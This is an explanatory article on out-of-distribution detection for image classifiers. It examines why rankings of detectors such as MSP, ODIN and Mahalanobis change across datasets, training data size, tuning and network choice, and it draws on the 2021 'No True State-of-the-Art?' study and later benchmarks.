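# "No True State-of-the-Art?": why rankings of out-of-distribution detectors change with the dataset

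## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how are its methods ranked?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Suppose a classifier has learned to distinguish three skin conditions in photographs, and a patient has a fourth. The classifier can only name one of its three, and may do so with high confidence. A safer system would flag the photograph and pass it to a doctor. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case of this kind. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had given a similar reason for working on the problem, which is that when a diagnostic model is confidently wrong, nothing in its output prompts anyone to check.

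In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution. This definition is very loose. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report finding no formal definition in earlier work and propose calling a distribution OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the ID distribution has practically none. By this definition, a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals. Tajwar and colleagues use a simpler condition, that the OOD data contain none of the classes in the ID data.

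That condition covers semantic shift but not covariate shift. Semantic shift is the arrival of new classes, like the fourth skin condition. The model cannot classify these inputs correctly, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Covariate shift is a change in how known classes look, as when a clinic buys a new camera, and the classifier can still give a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry picture of a dog as ID because it is still a dog. Most benchmarks test only semantic shift.

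Researchers also separate near-OOD data, which closely resemble the ID data, from far-OOD data, which clearly differ from them. In a standard example, a classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes of object, is then near-OOD, and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, is far-OOD. The distinction is harder to draw for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were to detect rather than by meaning.

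A detector gives each input x a score S(x), which is higher for inputs that look more like ID data, and flags the input as OOD when the score falls below a threshold. (Some papers reverse the sign.) The three detectors central to this subject are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without retraining it.

### Three detectors and what they assume

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. For each class i a neural network produces a raw number fᵢ(x), the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and MSP takes the largest:

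MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Suppose the skin classifier covers eczema, psoriasis and melanoma, and a photograph of eczema gets the logits 5, 4 and −3. Psoriasis is a close second because the two conditions look alike. The MSP score is 0.73. A photograph of a burn, which belongs to none of the three classes, gets the logits 2, 1.5 and 1 and a score of 0.51, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag it as out-of-distribution. But a photograph of ringworm, which is also outside the three classes, gets the logits 3, 1 and 1. Its score is 0.79, higher than the eczema photograph's, so the threshold would miss it.

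These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They argued that the method can still work because OOD inputs tend to get lower confidence than ID inputs, even when the confidence on OOD inputs is far too high.

ODIN is a variant of MSP with two additions, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced. One is a temperature T, a constant that divides every logit before the softmax:

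S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

With T = 1 this is MSP. With T = 1000 the three photographs score 0.3343 (eczema), 0.3338 (ringworm) and 0.3335 (burn). These scores are all just above one third, but a detector uses only their order, which is now right. Liang and colleagues explain why with a series expansion. At a high temperature the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 4.5 for the eczema, 2 for the ringworm and 0.75 for the burn. At T = 1 a single close runner-up can make the score low. That penalises ID images, which often have a close runner-up. In Liang and colleagues' example, a picture of a dog gets a high logit for "cat" and low ones for "car" and "truck".

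The other addition is a small change to the input. ODIN shifts every pixel by a fixed amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

It then scores the altered image x̃. The log of the score rises by roughly ε times the total size of the gradient, which Liang and colleagues observed tends to be larger for ID images. If two images both score 0.5 and their gradients have total sizes of 200 and 50, a change of ε = 0.001 raises their scores to about 0.61 and 0.53. Too large an ε spoils this separation because the approximation behind it breaks down.

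The Mahalanobis detector ignores the classifier's probabilities. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, look instead at the features, the list of numbers h(x) that the network computes in its penultimate layer, just before the logits. From the training data they calculate the mean feature vector μₖ of each class k. They also calculate one covariance matrix C for all classes together, which records how widely the features spread around their class means and in which directions. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that spread:

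M(x) = maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

In a simple example, there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the other class means are too far away to affect the scores. The eczema photograph lies 3 units from the eczema mean along the first feature, so it scores −(3/2)² = −2.25. The ringworm photograph is closer in ordinary distance, at 2 units, but it lies along the second feature, where ID images vary little, so it scores −(2/0.5)² = −16.

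Lee and colleagues justify the method by showing that if each class's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with the same covariance for every class, then the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. From this they infer that the features of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian, which the algebra suggests but does not prove. Their full method also alters the input much as ODIN does, and it combines scores from several layers of the network using learned weights. Tajwar and colleagues use only the penultimate layer, because learning the weights requires examples of OOD data.

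The detectors make different assumptions about how a network responds to OOD inputs. MSP and ODIN assume that the classifier will have low confidence, while the Mahalanobis detector assumes that the inputs' features will lie far from those of the training data. An input can satisfy one assumption and break the other. Lee and colleagues criticize MSP and ODIN because a softmax classifier can be very confident about an input far from the boundary between its classes, however strange the input is. Conversely, the Mahalanobis detector can miss an unfamiliar disease whose features resemble those of a familiar one. Li and colleagues have since argued that confidence and feature distance are both the wrong criteria for identifying OOD inputs.

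### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because, if OOD inputs are rare, a detector that never flags anything will be right nearly every time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which has been the main measure ever since. The AUROC equals the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

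A detector might give five ID photographs scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20, the last perhaps because it is badly lit, and four OOD photographs scores of 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. Pairing each ID photograph with each OOD one makes 20 pairs. The first four ID photographs score higher than all four OOD photographs, which accounts for 16 pairs, and the fifth scores higher than none. The AUROC is therefore 16/20, or 80%.

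AUROC covers all thresholds at once, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one. FNR@95, the false negative rate at 95%, is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is just strict enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. A lower FNR@95 is better. With four OOD photographs, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold must lie above 0.75. One ID photograph in five falls below that, so FNR@95 is 20%.

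Many papers instead report "FPR@95", a name that covers two different quantities, depending on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the same as the FNR@95 just described. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example, accepting 95% of five ID photographs means accepting all of them, including the badly lit one. This lowers the threshold to 0.20, where the detector also accepts every OOD photograph, so FPR@95 is 100%, compared with 20% under Zhang and colleagues' convention. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

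Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without saying so, and they named the versions FPR95_ID and FPR95_OOD. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, describe the same inconsistency and add that some papers never state which version they use. The inconsistency persists. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both define the measure as Liang and colleagues did, whereas OpenOOD v1.5 uses the other version.

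Whatever the measure, a detector's result applies to a dataset pair (one ID dataset and one OOD dataset), and it can change a great deal when the OOD dataset changes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ID images. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images in TinyImageNet (small versions of ImageNet photographs), 11.4% in LSUN (pictures of scenes) and 50.9% in SVHN.

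### How a detector became "state of the art"

Before 2021, researchers usually established a new detector as state-of-the-art by choosing some dataset pairs, running it and older detectors on each, and showing that the new one scored higher.

Hendrycks and Gimpel started the practice of using other datasets as OOD data. They tested MSP on CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, where its AUROC was 95%, and on handwritten digits against typeface characters, where it was 85%. They invited others to do better. Liang and colleagues then introduced ODIN, which cut the share of OOD images let through from 34.7% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, and they claimed "a new state-of-the-art performance". Most of their OOD datasets were either pictures quite unlike CIFAR or pure noise. They also tried one much closer pair, training a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and using the other 20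 as OOD data. ODIN's advantage nearly vanished there, with 81.1% of OOD images let through, against 84.1% with MSP. With TinyImageNet as the OOD data, the same network let through 22.7% with ODIN and 72.9% with MSP.

A year later, Lee and colleagues reported that the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN "in all tested cases", covering 18 combinations of network and dataset pair. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and LSUN as OOD data, it detected 90.9% of OOD images, compared with 45.6% for ODIN. Those results were for the full method. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a version that used a single layer and left the input unchanged had an AUROC of 93.9%, below ODIN's 96.7%, while the full method reached 99.1%.

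Tuning also improved the results. Both papers chose their settings using 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they then tested on, which isn't possible when the OOD inputs are unknown. Lee and colleagues also tried tuning without any OOD images, using adversarial images (ID images altered to fool the classifier) instead. Their detector still came first, but with CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the share of OOD images it caught fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN's share fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below plain MSP's 20.3%. The detectors' scores, and at times their ranking, therefore depended on whether they were tuned with images from the test dataset.

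In an early critique, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued that two datasets are too few to judge a detector, and proposed tuning it on one OOD dataset and testing it on another. To show the problem, they trained a deliberately naive classifier to separate one ID dataset from one OOD dataset. It was nearly perfect on those two, but its average accuracy dropped to 68% on a third dataset, where guessing gives 50%. ODIN did best on the larger and more realistic images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

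The habit continued despite the criticism. Zhang and colleagues later surveyed the datasets used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in the choice of pairs. They also list tuning on the OOD test data among the field's errors. Because each paper could choose its own pairs, the "state of the art" claims could all be accurate without showing which detector to use on a new dataset. Tajwar and colleagues investigated that question by running the detectors on the same trained networks and the same 16 dataset pairs, and found that no detector beat another on every pair.

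## What did the 2021 study find, and how strong is its evidence?

Tajwar and colleagues presented their study as a poster at a workshop of the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained classifiers on three ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each also served as OOD data for the other two, alongside four more datasets: CelebA (celebrity faces), STL-10 (objects much like those in CIFAR-10), TinyImageNet and LSUN. They used 16 of the 21 possible pairs, leaving out the three that matched a dataset with itself. They also excluded CIFAR-10 with STL-10, because the two share nine of their ten classes, and CIFAR-100 with CelebA, because CIFAR-100 includes classes of people.

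All the detectors used the same trained classifiers, 34-layer networks called ResNet-34s, so none could gain from a better-trained classifier. The results are averages of three runs. No detector had access to OOD data before the test, which ruled out the usual tuning. The authors therefore fixed ODIN's temperature at 1000 and switched off the small change that ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector normally make to the input.

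### How the rankings changed

With all the training data, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was higher than MSP's on 14 of the 16 pairs and higher than ODIN's on 12. ODIN's AUROC was higher than MSP's on 14.

The exceptions matter because some of them are clear reversals. For the classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis detector scored 88.1% and MSP 80.7%. With the same classifier and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, MSP scored 78.1% and the Mahalanobis detector 75.3%. Only the OOD images changed, so a researcher who tested on just one of these pairs would have drawn the opposite conclusion if they had picked the other.

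CIFAR-10 is near-OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) had already identified near-OOD data as a weakness of the Mahalanobis detector. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports the same weakness and cites Tajwar and colleagues, whose results support it only in part. When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 the OOD dataset, the images are just as similar, but the Mahalanobis detector scores higher than MSP (89.7% vs. 86.7%).

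The authors then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on only 3 of the 16 pairs. The table gives the AUROC (%) for six pairs and the mean of all 16, calculated from the study's results.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | MSP, all data | ODIN, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | MSP, 10% | ODIN, 10% | Mahalanobis, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
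| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 55.8 | 52.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.7 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 50.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| Mean of all 16 pairs | | 88.4 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.6 |

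Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis detector's decline to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. The network has 512 features, so the matrix has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries, and the detector estimated them from 5,000 CIFAR images instead of 50,000. Errors in the matrix can have large effects because the score uses the matrix's inverse. If the few training images happen to vary very little in some direction, even a small displacement in that direction produces a large distance.

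This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Training on less data also made the classifier worse, lowering its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.3% to 37.4%. A more direct test would keep the fully trained network and estimate only the covariance from fewer images. The Mahalanobis detector also didn't fail everywhere. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, its AUROC fell only from 95.1% to 89.7%, while ODIN's fell from 95.7% to 55.5%. Lee and colleagues had reported such robustness to small training sets as an advantage of their method. That robustness evidently depends on the OOD data too, since the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC dropped to 50.9%, about chance, with CIFAR-100 as ID and LSUN as OOD.

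The study proposes a detector, Pairwise OOD Detection (POD), that avoids the covariance matrix. For each class, POD averages the squared distances from an input's features to those of 20 training images, and then it takes the smallest of these averages. With a tenth of the data, POD beat the Mahalanobis detector on 10 pairs and MSP on 13, but lost to ODIN on 13.

### What tuning changes

The study also tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector using OOD images. It tried 44 settings of ODIN and 11 of the Mahalanobis detector on each pair and recorded the best AUROC, so these results are a best case.

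Tuning sometimes made a big difference. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN with all the training data, ODIN rose from 81.2% to 96.2% and overtook the Mahalanobis detector, which rose from 88.1% to 94.3%. The best settings also depended on the amount of training data. For this pair of datasets, the input change that worked best with all the data gave very poor results with a tenth of it, and vice versa.

The ranking of the two detectors still reversed. With all the data, the tuned Mahalanobis detector beat tuned ODIN on 11 of the 16 pairs. With a tenth of the data, ODIN won on the 10 pairs that had CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, and the Mahalanobis detector won on the 6 that had SVHN. With that little data, tuned ODIN also beat both MSP and POD on all 16 pairs, so the finding that no detector beats another on every pair holds only for the comparison without tuning.

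With all the training data, tuned ODIN did worse than MSP on two pairs, including CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (85.8% for ODIN, 86.7% for MSP). This is puzzling because one of the 44 settings, a temperature of 1 with no input change, makes ODIN identical to MSP, so tuned ODIN should never do worse. Perhaps the authors chose the settings in one run and applied them to the others.

### Two toy datasets

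Tajwar and colleagues constructed two small datasets of points on a plane to show that the inconsistency isn't due only to implementation. On each, they compared MSP, using a linear classifier, with a method that scores each point by its distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classified the ID test points perfectly.

In the first dataset, the two ID classes cluster around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points cluster around (6.5, 6.5). A boundary midway between the two classes passes through (−6, −6), about 5.7 units from the centre of each class and 17.7 units from the centre of the OOD cluster. A linear classifier's confidence rises with distance from the boundary, so it is more confident about every OOD point than about any ID point, and MSP's AUROC is therefore 0%. The distance score's AUROC is 100%, because the OOD points are about 12 units from the nearest class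 and the ID test points are close to their training points.

In the second dataset, one ID class consists of nine points in a ring around (−5, −5) and six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8). The other is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). The OOD points lie around (0, 0), between the classes. They are closer to the boundary than any ID point, so the classifier is less confident about them and MSP's AUROC is 100%. The distance score's AUROC is only 32.5%. The OOD points are about 1.1 units from the outliers, while neighbouring points are 1.7 units apart on the first ring and 1.0 on the second. Half of the ID points are test points, so an ID test point can easily be farther from its nearest training point than an OOD point is.

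An appendix to the study shows that the second example is a failure of one distance rule, not of distance-based detection in general. If the detector instead averages the distances to the training points in each class and takes the smallest average, as POD does, the AUROC rises to 100%, because the outliers no longer decide the result. Averaging over the classes as well lowers the AUROC to 0%, since the OOD points lie between the two classes. Neither example involves ODIN, a covariance matrix or a neural network, so they prove that geometry can reverse rankings but don't explain the reversals on images.

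### How much the win counts show

A win count treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 30. With a tenth of the training data, ODIN beat the Mahalanobis detector on 13 pairs, but their mean AUROCs were almost equal, at 77.8% and 77.6%, because two of the Mahalanobis detector's three wins were by 34.2 points (CIFAR-10 against SVHN) and 29.5 points (CIFAR-100 against SVHN). POD had the highest mean, 78.4%, despite losing to ODIN on 13 pairs.

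A couple of extreme pairs can also make a mean misleading. Here the extreme gaps came largely from running ODIN without its input change. After tuning, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector scored 93.5% and 93.4% on the first extreme pair, and both scored 82.7% on the second.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two methods. The test ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the methods, regardless of which did better, and adds up the ranks of each method's wins. In the low-data experiment, ODIN's ranks add up to 97 and the Mahalanobis detector's to 39. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven. With all the data, where the Mahalanobis detector has 12 wins, the chance is about one in fifteen. Neither result meets the usual standard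 of one in twenty, and both overstate the evidence, because the test assumes independent datasets and the 16 pairs share three ID datasets.

The six pairs with SVHN as the ID dataset add little information, because ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector differ by at most 0.8 points on each of them with all the data. On SVHN against CelebA, both score 97.0%, and ODIN wins only because the authors broke ties using FNR@95, where its rate is lower (9.6% compared with 9.9%).

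Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. The study reports its main results as averages with no measure of spread, but Zhang and colleagues give standard deviations over three runs. On near-OOD data, these were 1.85 points for ODIN and 2.40 for the Mahalanobis detector with CIFAR-10, but only about 0.1 with CIFAR-100. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes 1,000 simulations of several detectors on each of several image datasets. When the researchers compared averages of five simulations, ODIN came first most often, but two other methods also had a substantial chance of doing so.

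The choice of OOD images is a more serious problem. Six pairs use versions of TinyImageNet or LSUN that Liang and colleagues had shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. According to *CSI* (2020), a paper on another detection method, faulty resizing left artificial noise in these images. *CSI* demonstrated this with a score that uses no neural network. The score adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in an image and compares the total with the average for the training images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, this crude measure of smoothness had an AUROC of 95.7% on the resized LSUN images, higher than MSP, ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector achieved without tuning in the 2021 study. On properly resized images, its AUROC fell to 44.1%. Zhang and colleagues excluded both resized datasets from OpenOOD v1.5 because of these visible artifacts. They also removed 1,203 TinyImageNet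 images that overlapped with CIFAR, whereas Tajwar and colleagues kept the overlapping classes, arguing that there were few of them and that earlier papers had used the same pairs.

These six pairs affect the ranking. With all the training data, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on all six, which account for half of its 12 wins. Without the resized datasets and the pairs with SVHN as ID, six pairs remain, and each detector wins three. The main claim, that neither detector consistently beats the other, is therefore stronger without the doubtful pairs. Reducing the training data has less effect on the number of wins, taking the Mahalanobis detector from 3 to 2 instead of from 12 to 3, but the winner still changes on three of the six pairs.

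The result can also depend on the measure. On CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, ODIN has a slightly higher AUROC than MSP (90.4% versus 90.0%) but a much worse FNR@95 (63.1% versus 53.8%). Across all 16 pairs with full training data, ODIN beats MSP on 14 by AUROC but on only six by FNR@95, with MSP better on eight and two tied.

Finally, the study tested reduced forms of two detectors: ODIN with only its temperature, and the Mahalanobis detector with a single layer. This is a fair test of what someone can do without OOD data, but it doesn't refute the original claims for the full, tuned methods. The reduced Mahalanobis detector had already done worse than ODIN on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in Lee and colleagues' own tests.

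### What follows from the result

Tajwar and colleagues write that none of the methods is "inherently better" than the others. Their results support this in the sense that no method wins on every pair, but they don't show that all are equally good. With all the training data, the Mahalanobis detector had the highest mean AUROC of the three established detectors. It lost to ODIN by at most 3.2 points and beat it by as much as 8.4. Someone with plenty of training data and no idea what OOD inputs to expect would have had some reason to choose it, though the margin is modest and rests partly on the flawed images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers and again found that none was best throughout.

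"No True State-of-the-Art?" concludes that researchers have defined the problem too broadly. The standard definition requires only that the OOD data contain different classes, so it covers both CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and a detector suited to one may not suit the other. The paper recommends studying how the properties of datasets affect each detector, and looking for narrower problems on which detectors perform consistently. One proposal it discusses is to leave a class out of training and treat its images as OOD. But a narrower problem does not guarantee consistent rankings. The paper's comparison with tuning still produced a reversal between ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. It also cites a study of nine anomaly detectors, limited to damaged or corrupted images of known classes, in which the order differed between two datasets. Li and colleagues, who cite the 2021 study, instead blame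 the detectors themselves.

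## Has the finding held up, and what explains it?

Larger studies have since repeated the comparison with newer detectors, and they too found none that always ranks first. They also found that a detector's rank depends on how researchers trained the classifier. The 2021 study used the same training method for all detectors.

### A common benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, covers about 40 methods and four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K). For each ID dataset, the benchmark gives one average AUROC for near-OOD data and one for far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues tuned the detectors on OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test data.

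The clearest reversal is between two newer detectors, KNN and ASH. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example. ASH sets the smallest feature values to zero, rescales the rest and recomputes the logits. It then usually computes the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. The table gives the AUROC (%) for these two and the three older detectors.

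| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

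On near-OOD data, KNN beats ASH by 15 points with CIFAR-10 and loses to it by 7 with ImageNet-1K. The networks differ as well as the data, since the CIFAR-10 classifier is an 18-layer ResNet and the ImageNet-1K classifier has 50 layers. With ImageNet-200, whose classifier has 18 layers like the CIFAR-10 one, ASH leads by only 0.8 points. Changing the dataset therefore seems to be enough to eliminate KNN's lead, while the deeper network may account for some of ASH's lead on ImageNet-1K.

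Other reversals occur on a single network. With ImageNet-1K, MSP beats KNN by about 5 points on near-OOD data but loses by about 5 on far-OOD data. MSP also beats ODIN on near-OOD data with all four ID datasets but loses to it on far-OOD data with three of them. These cases are closest to the 2021 experiment because only the OOD images change.

The Mahalanobis detector's lead with full training data in the 2021 study has not held up. In OpenOOD v1.5, it scores below MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD data with every ID dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, it averages 58.7% on the near-OOD datasets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Tajwar and colleagues measured 75.3% with the same ID dataset, but on CIFAR-10 alone and with a different network.

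Zhang and colleagues believe that inconsistent evaluation partly explains why there is no clear winner. It can't directly explain the reversals in their own results, because they tested every detector under the same protocol. But it could contribute indirectly if detectors developed on different datasets ended up suited to those datasets.

A detector's performance can also depend on the network architecture. ReAct, which clips unusually high activations, and ASH were the two best detectors on the 50-layer ResNet, but both did much worse on vision transformers, a newer type of network. The modified Mahalanobis detector from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* worked much better on transformers than on ResNets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc detectors are tailored to convolutional networks such as ResNets.

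### How much depends on the classifier

Krumpl and colleagues gathered 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that had all been trained on ImageNet, the ID dataset, but in different ways. They tested 21 detectors on each classifier with eight OOD datasets, which fall into four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing) and synthetic (artificial images that imitate problems such as a sensor failure).

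The result is 56 × 21 × 8 = 9,408 AUROCs. To find out why they differ, Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides their variance into shares. The share for OOD category, for example, reflects how much the average AUROC differs among the four categories. An interaction is a departure from what such averages predict. There is no interaction between network and detector if detector A beats detector B by 5 points on every network. If A instead wins by 5 points on one network and loses by 5 on another, their averages are equal and the gap on each network is all interaction.

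| Source of variation in AUROC | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2 |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21.1 |
| Network | 9.7 |
| Interaction of all three | 8.7 |
| Detector | 7.1 |
| Interaction of detector and OOD category | 5.3 |
| Interaction of network and OOD category | 3.4 |
| Remainder | 10.6 |

The largest share means only that some OOD data are harder for detectors in general. The interaction of detector and OOD category, which bears most directly on the 2021 claim, accounts for 5.3% of the variance, compared with 7.1% for differences in the detectors' overall averages. So after averaging over the 56 networks, about two fifths of the variance between detectors (5.3 of 12.4 points) depends on the kind of OOD data.

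This figure is only a rough guide to how often rankings reverse. If one detector beats another by 10 points in one category and by 2 in the next, that counts as an interaction even though the ranking stays the same. The analysis can also miss reversals between two datasets in the same category, which it counts in the remainder. The figure also depends on which datasets are included. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the digits and clothing, the interaction of detector and category fell to 2.6%.

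The interaction between network and detector is four times as large as the interaction between detector and category. Some of the network-detector interaction comes from training methods that improve accuracy but compress the features. One such recipe, TorchVision 2, uses blended and spliced training images, among other techniques. It raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% but cut the features' variance by about three quarters. The mean AUROC over all detectors and OOD datasets fell from 89.1% to 74.3%.

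ReAct, for example, relies on a pattern in conventionally trained networks, where OOD inputs produce lower and more variable activations than ID inputs. TorchVision 2 changes that pattern, and ReAct's FPR@95 rose from 16.8% to 88.6%. Detectors based on distances or broader statistics of the features were more stable.

Some detectors are still better than others. Krumpl and colleagues ranked them from 1 to 21 on each network, so the average rank was 11. SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales activations without removing any, had the best mean rank, 5.15. MSP was among the lower-ranked detectors. A Friedman test, which checks whether mean ranks differ by more than chance, gave a p-value far below 0.001.

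That p-value should be read with some caution, because 15 of the 56 networks are variants of one method, adversarial training, and so are not independent. The order at the top is also uncertain, because SCALE's 95% confidence interval (4.08 to 6.22) overlaps with that of GRAM (5.84 to 7.24, with a mean rank of 6.54).

GRAM's high rank is surprising because it did badly in OpenOOD v1.5. This detector checks whether correlations between features in several layers of the network are within the range seen in training. Zhang and colleagues reported AUROCs of 61.7% on near-OOD data and 79.7% on far-OOD data with ImageNet-1K. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, GRAM scored about 89.7% across the four categories.

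The most likely cause of this gap is the software, which would mean that at least one large disagreement between the two rankings comes from the code and not the data. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified copy of OpenOOD in which GRAM follows its official implementation and uses intermediate layers, which suggests that the original did not. The two added categories can't account for the gap, because even with perfect scores on both, GRAM's OpenOOD results would average only about 85%. The range of networks doesn't explain it either, since GRAM did slightly better on the standard ResNet-50, the type of network OpenOOD used, than on the 56 networks overall.

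### What a classifier does not learn

Both benchmarks show that rankings change, but neither was designed to explain why. Li and colleagues point to the features that classifiers learn. Classifiers are trained to find features that separate their own classes, and those features may not separate the classes from anything else.

To illustrate this, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy without having to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they used dogs as OOD data, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance.

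They next measured how much of the necessary information is missing in larger networks. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell ID from OOD images using features from four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle should be hard to beat because it learns from OOD data that real detectors don't have. It still could not clearly separate ImageNet from the more difficult OOD datasets.

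Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error "irreducible" for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only use a flat boundary. The Mahalanobis detector uses a curved one, which might separate some images that a flat one can't. The limit also doesn't apply to detectors such as GRAM that use earlier layers.

Missing information can make an OOD dataset hard for every detector, but it doesn't explain why their rankings change. Li and colleagues came closer to explaining that with a second experiment, in which they reduced the features to a small number of principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. They calculated these from ID and OOD images together, tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 components, and kept the number that worked best for the Mahalanobis detector. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, so much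 of its error had come from features irrelevant to the task.

A simplified calculation shows why irrelevant features make detection so much worse. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only by a shift of 4 units in one feature. A Mahalanobis detector that uses only that feature has an AUROC of about 99.5%. One that uses all 512 features adds up 512 squared deviations. For ID inputs, this sum averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The shift raises the average for OOD inputs by only 16, so the AUROC drops to about 64%.

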